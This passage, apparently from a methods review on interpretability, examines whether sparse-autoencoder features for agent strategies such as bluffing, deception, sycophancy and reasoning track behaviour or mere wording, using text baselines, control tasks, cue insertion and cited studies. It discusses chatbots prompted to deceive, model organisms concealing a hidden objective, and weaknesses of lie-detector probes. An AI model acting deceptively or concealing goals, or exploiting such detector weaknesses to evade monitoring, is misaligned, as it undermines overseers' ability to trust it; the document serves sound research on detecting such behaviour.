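| Role instruction (ruthless) | High | High | Low | High |
| Length | High | Low | Low | High |
| Stage (last round) | High | Low | High | High |

No two rows are the same, so a clean pattern of results identifies one explanation, and values between 1.5 and 3 suggest a mixture. Turn A best separates the claim from the cues, because all six cues predict a high value there and the claim predicts a low one. However, the inbox in Turn A contains an offer where it used to be empty, so a low value could also mean that the feature simply responds to an empty inbox. The experimenters can test this by adding a seller with an empty inbox who truthfully tells the buyer that nobody else has made an offer. The claim predicts a low value for that turn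 as well.

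## Measuring how much surface cues already explain

Before writing turns A to D for the van negotiation, researchers can check how well surface cues alone separate the bluffs from the honest turns. This check requires no intervention on the model and usually no new episodes. If counting the phrase "another offer" identifies the bluffs 90% of the time, a feature with the same accuracy is not yet evidence that the model represents strategy beyond wording.

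Wording can give away a great deal. Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *RogueAI*, describe a detective game in which a player questions two chatbots about an incident, such as an offensive email from a festival's account, and then shuts one of them off. Both chatbots run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The system prompt of one tells it to answer truthfully, while the other's makes it the culprit and permits it to lie. Visitors to an Italian science festival completed 415 games and picked the deceiver in 56.6% of them, barely better than guessing. Yet the two chatbots wrote differently:

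| Average per answer | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Hedging words | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Question marks | 0.12 | 0.36 |

A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of its inputs, picked the deceiver in 75.6% of games from word counts, hedges, question marks and ellipses. Always picking the chatbot with shorter answers was right in 60.8%. The deceivers turned questions back on the player three times as often, so a feature for "asks the user a question" would look like a deception feature on this data. A feature labelled "deceives its partner" would have to do clearly better than 75.6% to be interesting. Even then, the labels record each chatbot's role, not whether each answer was a lie, because the deceptive chatbot was free to tell the truth in any answer.

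### Baselines that see only the text

Each baseline below tests a different cheap explanation for a feature's score.

| Baseline | What may explain the score if the feature does no better |
|---|---|
| Keyword count | A few words chosen in advance |
| Bag of words | The overall vocabulary |
| Text embedding | The topic or gist |
| Length, position and format | The shape of the text and its place in the episode |
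| Language model reading the transcript | Anything a careful reader could infer |
| Random dictionary | The search over many directions |
| Untrained network | Which words occur, since this survives random processing |

A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and learns a weight for every word, and often for every pair of neighbouring words. The usual version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a simple rule for using it. A probe is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest baseline without access to the activations:

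$$h_{\text{adds}} = \text{best probe accuracy} - \text{strongest baseline accuracy}$$

A probe's high score is less impressive when a classifier trained only on the text nearly matches it. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier detected sycophantic replies from Gemma-3-12B with an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions. Probes on the activations beat it by only 0.01 to 0.03. For Llama-3.1-8B, the margin was 0.03 to 0.08. With margins this small, the dataset can't distinguish a probe for sycophancy from a probe for sycophantic vocabulary. This doesn't prove that the probes read vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same answers in different ways.

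On other tasks, word-based classifiers predict little. *The Point of No Return* (2026) tries to predict when a model's reasoning commits it to deception. TF-IDF classifiers stayed near chance, whether they read only the current sentence or all the reasoning so far, while activations carried a useful signal. This largely rules out vocabulary as the source of that signal, but a more capable reader might still be able to make the prediction from the text.

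Bag-of-words classifiers are easy to beat wherever word order matters. For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 for TF-IDF and 0.97 for a method based on activations, partly because TF-IDF misses that "not bad" is praise. Beating TF-IDF in this way shows that a feature can handle negation, not that it tracks a plan. Text embeddings, which use a separate model to turn a passage into one vector, capture more of the meaning and are a harder baseline to beat.

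The gap between a probe and its baselines is most informative when surface cues are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probes scored 94.0% and the best text classifier 86.0%. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes scored 60.5% and the text classifiers between 35.9% and 38.6%. The probes' lead grew from 8 points to 22, so they had clearly learned something beyond vocabulary. But their accuracy also fell by about a third, which suggests they had relied on the cues too.

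A fair baseline needs as much labelled data as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF's AUROC on toxic language rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. The baseline should also read the same text as the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes for an agent's decision to intervene with a TF-IDF classifier on the prompt. The probes did only modestly better than the classifier before the agent reasoned, and much better afterwards. *Why2Speak* concludes that information about the decision appears during reasoning. But the reasoning is also text, and a baseline that reads it might score much closer to the probes.

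Sometimes a surface cue appears before the scored text. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. The system prompt alone perfectly predicted which answers were false. The researchers therefore also placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, and many of the eight published probes they tested then failed. Many of the probes also tracked the probability the model assigned to a reply, which word counts would miss. Anyone with access to the model can compute this probability and add it as a baseline.

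A language model that reads the whole transcript is the hardest text baseline to beat. This baseline is especially important for features from a separate reader model, whose only input is the same transcript. If the language model does as well as the feature, the feature's score is not evidence of access to a hidden plan, though the feature may still be useful for searching transcripts with less compute.

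### Length and format

Output length can explain results that appear to be about meaning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that a count of hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted whether Qwen3-8B had solved a maths problem, with an AUROC of 0.807. After the researchers removed the part of the count that output length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Length can't explain the hedging in RogueAI this way, because the deceivers hedged more in shorter answers.

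SAE features can also encode response length. Zhang and colleagues found clusters of step-level features for responses under 1,000 tokens and over 8,000, and these clusters were clearer in the middle and late layers than in the early ones. A feature read from one short reasoning step may therefore indicate that the whole response is long.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) gives a practical way to control for this. It sorts texts into bins by length, removes any remaining linear trend within each bin, and computes the AUROC inside each bin. The bins then count in proportion to $P_b$, the number of positive-negative pairs in bin $b$:

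$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{length-controlled}} = \frac{\sum_b P_b\,\text{AUROC}_b}{\sum_b P_b}$$

*Self-Attention as Transport* reports the larger of this value and one minus it, because its scores may work in either direction. A test of a labelled feature shouldn't do this, because the label already implies a direction. A feature labelled "deceives its partner" should have high values on bluffs, and counting the reverse as a success would push even random noise above 0.5.

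Many signals remain after controlling for length. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses a score summed over an answer's tokens, which therefore grows with length. Removing the effect of length changed the AUROC for single answers by at most 0.01, except in one comparison, where it fell from 0.88 to 0.81. Controlling for length can also remove evidence of the strategy itself, such as when a seller keeps its bluffs short to avoid questions, so it is best to report scores with and without the control.

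Format can be just as misleading. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model recognises it is being tested, usually by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chats. Benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probe accuracy may reflect that layout unless the experiment controls for it.

### Control tasks

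The idea of measuring what a classifier can achieve without the property of interest goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A flexible enough probe might simply memorise a tag for each word. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe again. They called the difference in accuracy selectivity:

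$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe scored almost the same on the real tags, 97.2%, but 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. The neural network's result was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that this one hardly resembles language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so pure memorisation is the best strategy.

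The design adapts well to agent episodes, where position is an obvious cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would produce a correct answer when transplanted. Early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent control for the van example would shuffle the "bluff" and "honest" labels within each round of bargaining and rerun the whole search for a feature.

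### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

Shuffled labels show what a search can find by luck, but not whether the SAE's training contributed anything. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding part of each dictionary at or near random values. The best of these restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on label quality (0.87 against 0.90), predicting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

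The closest match came from dictionaries whose directions could move slightly from their random starting points. Dictionaries with fully frozen directions did worse at editing facts, scoring 0.57 to 0.62. In the single-feature test, though, a dictionary with frozen random directions scored 0.70, matching the trained SAE at the same sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since among tens of thousands of features some will match almost any concept by chance. Looking for one feature that separates bluffs from honest turns is also a single-feature test.

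The random dictionary must go through the same selection as the real one, because comparing a selected SAE feature with a few unselected random directions would make the SAE look better than it is. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the results of clinical trials, built a random dictionary by multiplying each activation by a random matrix $R$ and setting negative values to zero, $\text{ReLU}(R\mathbf{h})$. In one setting, its probe used 107 SAE features. To match that number, the researchers loosened the probe's penalty until it used at least 107 random directions, kept the 107 with the largest weights, and fitted the probe again.

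Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the weights of the Pythia language models themselves, trained SAEs on them, and had another model write and score labels for the features. In many settings the scores were similar to those for the trained models. However, in the trained models, a feature's activity spread over more distinct tokens in later layers, while features of the randomised models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A randomised network can't plan, but its activations still carry information about which words it has read. Their average over a turn should therefore contain much of the information in a bag of words, and any strategy feature ought to outperform that average easily.

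Checking how a single token-level feature's activations are spread over tokens is also useful before pooling, provided the check includes weak activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 features of a Gemma SAE by hand and judged 19 of the automatic labels inadequate. The strongest activations often suggested a clean pattern, but the weaker ones, which made up more than 98% of the total, were much noisier.

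### False finds among 262,144 features

Some public dictionaries have 262,144 features. Even if none of them were related to bluffing, testing each at $p < 0.01$ would flag about 2,600. With 50 bluffs and 50 honest turns, the AUROC of a pure-noise feature has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of 262,144 independent noise features would score around 0.77. With 1,000 turns of each kind, it would score about 0.56. Real features overlap and are mostly zero, which changes the exact figures, but a high score from a small sample is weak evidence when it is the best of so many features.

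Statistical corrections help with this. The crudest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here turns 0.05 into about 0.0000002. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a less severe method called knockoffs. It builds a synthetic counterpart for each feature, with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the label, and keeps the features that predict the label clearly better than their counterparts do. Among the 512 most active features in a Pythia-70M dictionary, it kept 129 for predicting whether a film review was positive, with a target of at most 10% false positives among those kept. The guarantee assumes that feature values follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit because most of them are zero. A strict filter also discards weak signals along with noise, so the result doesn't establish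 Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal.

No correction of this kind removes surface cues. A feature for the word "awful" does predict bad reviews, and a feature for the phrase "another offer" does predict the van seller's bluffs, so both would pass any test for chance.

The most reliable way to guard against chance results is to use separate data for each decision. One part is for finding candidate features, another for choosing the layer, pooling rule and threshold, and a third for testing the final choice once. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used a 60/20/20 split for training the SAE, scoring features and testing them. The twelve features it first ranked as most selective had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few to test, so it then required at least 60 occurrences. For agents, each episode should stay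 within one part, preferably together with all other episodes from the same scenario. Otherwise turns from one negotiation, with the same van and the same phrases, can appear in more than one part.

Even held-out data can mix several differences together. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755, grouping the prompts by task, answer and length. When they pooled the groups, most of a typical probe's coefficient came from differences between groups, such as length, rather than differences among comparable prompts.

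A comparison of concealment with confession shows which further controls are worth running. Suppose a model organism has a hidden objective, and for each question there is one reply that conceals it and one that confesses. The question is the same within each pair, but concealing replies may contain more stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model". Three extra runs help to locate the difference:

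- Score the same features on pairs that differ in some other behaviour. If they separate those pairs too, they probably track general style.
- Feed the same replies to the original model, before anyone trained the hidden objective into it. If the features separate them equally well, the text is enough to explain the result, since this model has nothing to conceal.
- Pool over the reply alone and then over the whole conversation. A difference that disappears in the longer span comes from the reply's own tokens, which may mean wording, or may simply mean that the shared question diluted it.

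### Strategy and wording in the Diplomacy study

Yan and colleagues looked for strategic behaviour in long agent episodes of Diplomacy, a game in which seven players each control a major power, negotiate by message, and move armies and fleets to win territory. They trained Qwen3-235B to play in two runs, one of which improved while the other stalled. Each run had 25 batches of 128 games, for 6,400 episodes in all. The reward came mostly from gaining supply centres, the territories that decide the game, but the agent also earned 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases.

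For the main analysis, Yan and colleagues took 900 episodes from the successful run, each about 50,000 tokens long. The dictionary of the reader model, Gemma 3 27B, has 262,000 features, and they pooled each one by sum, mean, maximum and whether it fired at all. They then used two kinds of correlation to measure how closely each result followed the training batch, which gave about two million scores. About 60% of the features rose over training. Longer outputs in later games could produce this pattern, especially under the sum, and the reward for messages gave the agent a reason to write more.

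A language model labelled the high-scoring features, rated how interesting they were, and grouped similar ones into "Meta-Features", such as an imperial persona. For comparison, other language models summarised the episodes and proposed their own hypotheses about what had changed. To test all of these, the researchers gave judge models two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five. The judges had to say which came earlier, with and without a hypothesis as a hint.

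| Source of the hypothesis | Hints that helped significantly | Expected by chance, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped SAE features | 26 of 29 | 1.5 |
| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 | 1 |
| Language-model summaries | 3 of 14 | 0.7 |

Chance can't explain the grouped features' result. The average gain for SAE features fell only from 8 points to 7 when the researchers drew both excerpts at random, rather than taking the one meant to show a behaviour from a passage where the feature had fired. The original method could have made the hints look better than they were.

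The test measures whether a label describes a visible change over training. The most helpful hint, worth 53 points, was that the agent corrects itself mid-thought with phrases such as "Wait". The next, worth 46.8, was the imperial persona, with its Napoleonic talk and royal titles. A keyword list would capture both. Yan and colleagues made such lists, with 20 to 50 words per feature, and found that the keyword counts closely followed the features' values over training. They present this as confirmation that the features are real and coherent. It also supports the reading that the features track wording, although any two quantities that rise over 25 batches will correlate. Comparing episodes within one batch would show whether a feature carries information beyond its keyword counts.

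People found the hints harder to use. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 85% of the grouped features helpful, compared with 63% of the single ones. In a second study, 32 volunteers tried to tell early excerpts from late ones. Hints from 7 of 12 grouped features and 1 of 6 summary hypotheses raised their accuracy, but the study collected only 277 answers, or about eight per hypothesis with the hint and eight without. The best hint, which described possessive language about territory such as "my territory" and "your domain", raised accuracy by 52 points. A hint from the summaries that the agent had become more deceptive lowered accuracy by 23 points, probably because someone who sees 250 tokens of friendly diplomacy can't tell whether the agent attacked on the next move.

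Yan and colleagues also compared the successful run with the stalled one. From batch 6, three batches before the rewards separated, a classifier using 20 features could distinguish episodes from the two runs with an AUROC above 0.8. Most of this performance came from one feature, tied to the tool call that ends a phase of the game, which rose in the successful run and stayed flat in the other. This is a real difference in behaviour and a useful early warning, but counting the tool call in the logs would probably have worked as well. With only one run of each kind, we can't tell whether the difference predicts failure in general.

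The most interesting find was a pair of features for duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries. A search for repeated text confirmed that both became more common late in training. The features were valuable because the researchers had not thought to count duplicates. Duplicate messages earned a reward but duplicate diary entries did not, so an agent repeating itself to collect the reward would have no reason to do so in its diary. The diary entries therefore suggest a general habit of repetition rather than a strategy.

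Finally, the researchers turned ten of the behaviours into advice and added it to the prompt of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose by 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65, which they report as significant ($t = 2.91$, $p = 0.006$). These statistics don't match the described experiment of ten games with the advice and ten without. If the reported spreads of 8.06 and 2.24 are standard deviations, then for $n$ games in each group

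$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/n}}$$

which is 2.06 for ten games and 2.91 for twenty. Either there were forty games, or someone entered the total of twenty as the size of each group. With ten games each, $p$ is between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the version of the test.

Even a solid improvement would be weak evidence about the features, because the experiment changed the prompt, not the activations. Two of the ten pieces of advice, to focus on Germany and to take calculated risks, match hypotheses from the summaries, not from the SAE. The prompt also contained thirty sample messages and diary entries, while the comparison group got no advice. Comparing it with an equally long prompt built from behaviours that did not change over training would show whether the choice of features mattered.

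## Adding and removing the cue words

Text baselines show how well surface cues could account for a feature's score, but not whether the feature responds to those cues. To test this, experimenters insert the suspected cues where the behaviour is absent and remove them where it is present. A feature that tracks the behaviour should stay low on the first kind of text and high on the second. For backtracking, Wang and colleagues give the examples "Please wait by the entrance", which contains the usual cue word "wait" without any change of plan, and "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which changes the plan without using the word.

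Both halves of the test are needed because a feature that never fires would pass when cue words are added, and one that always fires would pass when they are removed. Nearly all the results below concern features for reasoning, not for deception or other strategies, so they are better evidence about the method and SAEs in general than about agents.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on non-reasoning text just because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider". And it must keep firing when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and tone but not the logic.

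They found their candidates by contrastive selection. The reasoning texts came from two datasets, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, both with the reasoning written out. The other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's maximum over the tokens. Then they ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

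$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is a feature's average value in each group and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the standard deviation within the groups, so a $d$ of 1 means that the averages lie one standard deviation apart. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 features in each configuration. In the main experiments, the average $d$ of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, which counts as medium to large by convention. The separation was still modest, because in one configuration where they ranked by AUROC instead, the top 100 averaged only 0.667. A feature with that score misses a lot of reasoning or fires on a lot of other text, which means that many candidates only loosely met even the first condition.

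The injection test checks the second condition. For each feature, the researchers listed the tokens, pairs and triples that activated it most strongly, and inserted a few of them into 500 non-reasoning texts. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them, replacing random words with them, or adding them along with the words that usually precede them. They compared the feature's values on these texts with its values on 500 unaltered texts, and classified the feature by the largest $d$ that any of the eight methods produced.

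| Class | Largest $d$ | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | $p < 0.01$ |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | $p < 0.01$ |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | $p < 0.05$ |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | Or $p \geq 0.05$ at any size |

Ma and colleagues report results for 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking rule. In the 14 main configurations, which used Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 45% to 90% of the candidate features responded to the inserted tokens. Across all 22, including those in the appendices, the range was 43% (in two Gemma 2 configurations) to 96% (under one of the other ranking rules). These figures include features that responded weakly. Fully token-driven features made up 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations and 1% to 8% in the Gemma 2 models. The models differ so much that a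 result for one SAE is a poor guide to another.

Mean activations can overstate the effect of the inserted words. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, insertion raised the candidates' mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 for real reasoning text, and Ma and colleagues describe this as parity. But a few very large values dominate these means. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, less than half the 144.2 for reasoning text.

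The results also show that checking how a feature's activation is spread over tokens can't replace the injection test. For each feature, Ma and colleagues computed the share of its activation that came from its 30 strongest tokens. The average share was lowest, at 40%, for layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B on the maths problems. Those features looked the least tied to particular words, yet 90% of them responded to injection, as high a proportion as in any of the main configurations.

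### Counterexamples written by a language model

A context-dependent feature might still track a style of writing that three inserted tokens can't imitate, so Ma and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples to up to 20 such features per configuration. They gave Gemini each feature's strongest tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it, with the activation marked on each token, and Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. In each round, Gemini wrote five non-reasoning texts that fit the pattern and five paraphrases of the activating texts that avoided the pattern.

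A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half the maximum it had reached on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search stopped after finding three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then gave a final verdict based on all the evidence.

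The researchers examined 248 features in the main configurations, and none passed. Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Another 116 context-dependent features were not tested because the researchers drew a sample wherever there were more than 20. No feature they examined in the additional models passed either.

One feature responded to the phrasing "To do this, I first need to", followed by "then" and "must". It fired on a text that begins "To reach the ancient temple ruins, tourists first need to traverse", and on others about hikers and privacy policies. Another feature was active while a model worked out how many of Jane's seven stickers remain after she gives away four. It did not fire on a paraphrase that does the same subtraction without "I", "first" or "need to", though a feature for arithmetic reasoning should have.

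The choice of dataset also strongly affected which features became candidates. For the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, the maths problems and the general questions shared between 11 and 32 of their top 100 features. If the features tracked reasoning itself, the lists would probably overlap more. Repeating the selection on a second set of episodes is an easy check for strategy features too.

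### Why a sparse dictionary can keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such results. They model the activation of a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ with strength $a$. The second part, which has overall strength $b$ and is spread randomly over $n$ other directions, represents everything that varies between equally good ways of writing the same reasoning. The dictionary contains all of these directions and they are perpendicular, so any loss must come from the penalty $\lambda$ for using features.

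With perpendicular directions, each feature value $z$ can be worked out separately. If the activation contains an amount $x$ of a direction, the best $z$ minimises

$$(x - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$$

For positive $z$, the slope of this expression is $2(z - x) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the minimum is at $z = 0$. The penalty therefore subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every large coordinate and sets every small one to zero. The cue is one large coordinate, so it shrinks by $\lambda/2$ but remains nonzero. The varied part has the same total strength however many directions it covers, so each of its coordinates has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$, which gets smaller as the number of directions grows.

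The outcome depends on how the threshold compares with that typical size:

$$u = \frac{\lambda/2}{b/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}, \qquad \text{recovered share of the varied part} \leq \frac{2\phi(u)}{u}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. If $\lambda$ is $0.2b$, the threshold is $0.1b$. The last column below uses an exact formula from the proof, $2\left[(1+u^2)(1-\Phi(u)) - u\,\phi(u)\right]$, where $\Phi(u)$ is the area under the curve to the left of $u$.

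| Directions $n$ | Typical coordinate | $u$ | Bound on share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.100b$ | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | $0.050b$ | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | $0.033b$ | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue of strength $b$ retains a strength of $0.9b$ in every row. SAEs that drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the $K$ largest values behave similarly. With $K = 10$ and 900 directions, a second theorem shows that the recovered share is at most 19%.

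The derivation explains how a feature could separate reasoning from other text while representing almost nothing but the cue, but it doesn't show that the surviving direction has to represent a word. If a model represents "I am hiding this from the user" along one stable direction while the wording varies, the same derivation implies that the feature keeps the strategy and loses the wording. The derivation also treats activations very simply, whereas real dictionaries have to learn their directions and can devote a separate feature to each common variety of reasoning. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

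### Whether any feature could pass

A test that rejects all 248 features needs a positive control, a feature that everyone agrees should pass. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the features were bad or the test was impossible to pass.

Taking the largest effect from eight insertion methods favours a positive result, but chance explains little of the result here. With 500 texts in each group, the $d$ of a feature that ignores the insertion has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so $d$ would exceed 0.2 in at least one of eight attempts less than 1% of the time. The effects are therefore real, but they show only that some insertion activates the feature. In the configuration that Ma and colleagues analysed in detail, inserting tokens at the front had the largest effect for 70% of the features. Three loose words at the start of a web page are not natural text, and the altered pages were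 compared with untouched pages rather than with pages that began with three unrelated words. Pooling by maximum makes this problem worse.

The counterexample search is harder to judge because it keeps trying paraphrases, up to 50, until it succeeds. If each paraphrase were an independent draw, even a very good feature that fires on 90% of faithful paraphrases would miss at least three of the 50 in 89% of searches. The speed of the searches is better evidence than their outcome. Among the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, 75% were settled within two rounds, or ten paraphrases. The 90% feature would miss at least three of its first ten only 7% of the time. However, Gemini was trying to silence the features, so its paraphrases were not random draws. Only a control feature would show how quickly Gemini can silence a sound one.

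Ordinary features with clear meanings also sometimes fail to fire on texts that fit them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features in a Gemma 2 dictionary whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who didn't know which texts were which, judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. A few misses therefore don't prove a label wrong. But most well-labelled features fired on more than half of the new texts, so the share of misses is a better measure than whether there are any.

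Some of the printed counterexamples are also open to dispute. The text about the temple ruins sets out steps towards a goal, so a planning feature should fire on it. One paraphrase that stopped a feature from firing begins "Healthcare benefits significantly from machine learning integration" and then lists applications. It keeps the answer but drops the deliberation that led to it, and the feature may have been tracking that deliberation. People who haven't seen the activations should check that each rewrite keeps or removes the behaviour as intended.

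A graded score avoids the all-or-nothing verdict. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, reran the injection test on the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and compared paraphrases with shuffled text, which keeps every token but destroys the meaning. For each version they computed the share of the original activation that remained, after subtracting the value on an unrelated text:

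$$R = \frac{z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}{z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unrelated}}}, \qquad S = \text{median } R_{\text{paraphrase}} - \text{median } R_{\text{shuffled}}$$

If a feature typically has a value of 10 on the original, 7 on the paraphrase, 4 on the shuffled text and 1 on an unrelated text, $R$ is 0.67 for the paraphrase and 0.33 for the shuffled text, so $S$ is 0.33. A negative $S$ means that the feature depends more on the words than on their combined meaning. Across 96 features, the median $S$ rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent one. The two kinds of test therefore agree to some extent, and the context-dependent features are more robust than the others. Giving every feature the same verdict hides this difference.

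A feature that fires often will fire on many paraphrases by chance. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting how often the feature fires on paraphrases of unrelated texts. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and people checked whether each one kept the original meaning.

There is also direct evidence that some SAE features don't follow wording. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the Gemma-3-27B features active on English sentences with those active on Russian paraphrases, which share neither words nor alphabet with the English. It concludes that the features encode meaning that largely survives the change. This makes it implausible that SAEs capture only words. But the result concerns whole sets of features and the content of single sentences, so it doesn't show that any particular feature tracks meaning, let alone a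 strategy.

Ma and colleagues don't make that blanket claim either. They limit their conclusion to single features that contrastive selection picked out in the settings they studied. A feature might respond to a cue and to reasoning at once, and reasoning might be spread over many features or stored in a form that no single direction captures. They recommend treating a contrastive difference as a hypothesis to test. (They also amplified three of the features, which left benchmark scores unchanged or lowered them, though they don't regard steering as a reliable sign of what a feature represents.)

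### Fixed rewrites for five kinds of reasoning

Wang and colleagues avoided the open-ended search by fixing their features, thresholds and number of texts in advance. They tested five relations: causal explanation, planning, backtracking, reasoning from an assumption, and induction. For each, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages of about 280 to 420 words. They told it to include several cue words in some passages and none in others, so that no cue would predict the relation perfectly. For each relation, they used 400 passages to choose one feature from each SAE and held out the other 100.

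To be selected, a feature had to fire more often on its own relation than on the other four or on ordinary text from the Pile. This is stricter than comparing only with web text, because it excludes features for DeepSeek's prose style, which would fire on all five relations. Wang and colleagues then set each threshold so that the feature fired on at most 5% of 208 Pile documents.

With the features and thresholds frozen, the model wrote two new passages for each held-out one:

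- The cue-free passage keeps the relation, the broad topic and the approximate length. It removes the listed cue words, their variants and direct equivalents, and uses new people, places and sentence structures.
- The cue-only passage keeps the topic, people and setting but discards the events and the relation. It has to include the words that had activated the token-level features.

Automatic checks and a blind review removed failed rewrites before scoring. Mean-Chunk, the SAE that reconstructs the average activation of a passage, detected 66% of the 100 cue-free backtracking passages (95% interval about 56% to 75%). Both token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, detected fewer than 5%. The thresholds allow features to fire on up to 5% of ordinary documents, so the token-level features detected cue-free backtracking no better than chance. Wang and colleagues report that Mean-Chunk also rejected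 the cue-only passages.

Their combined score for all five relations gives more detail on the cue-only half. It averages the share of cue-free passages detected, $R$, and the share of cue-only passages rejected, $100 - F$, where $F$ is the share that wrongly triggered the feature. A feature that never fires gets 50, and so does one that always fires or fires at random. Rearranging the average gives

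$$R - F = 2 \times \text{score} - 100$$

| SAE | Combined score | $R - F$ in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal (token-level) | 25.9 | −48.2 |
| BatchTopK (token-level) | 46.6 | −6.8 |
| Joint-Chunk, three alternative settings | 59.2 to 64.0 | +18.4 to +28.0 |

The temporal SAE had the best recall on the original passages, but its features fired far more often on the cues without the reasoning than on the reasoning without the cues. Someone who tested the detectors only on the original passages would therefore have chosen the worst one. The Joint-Chunk features clearly fired more often on the reasoning, but the gap was only 18 to 28 points, far below the 100 points of a perfect detector.

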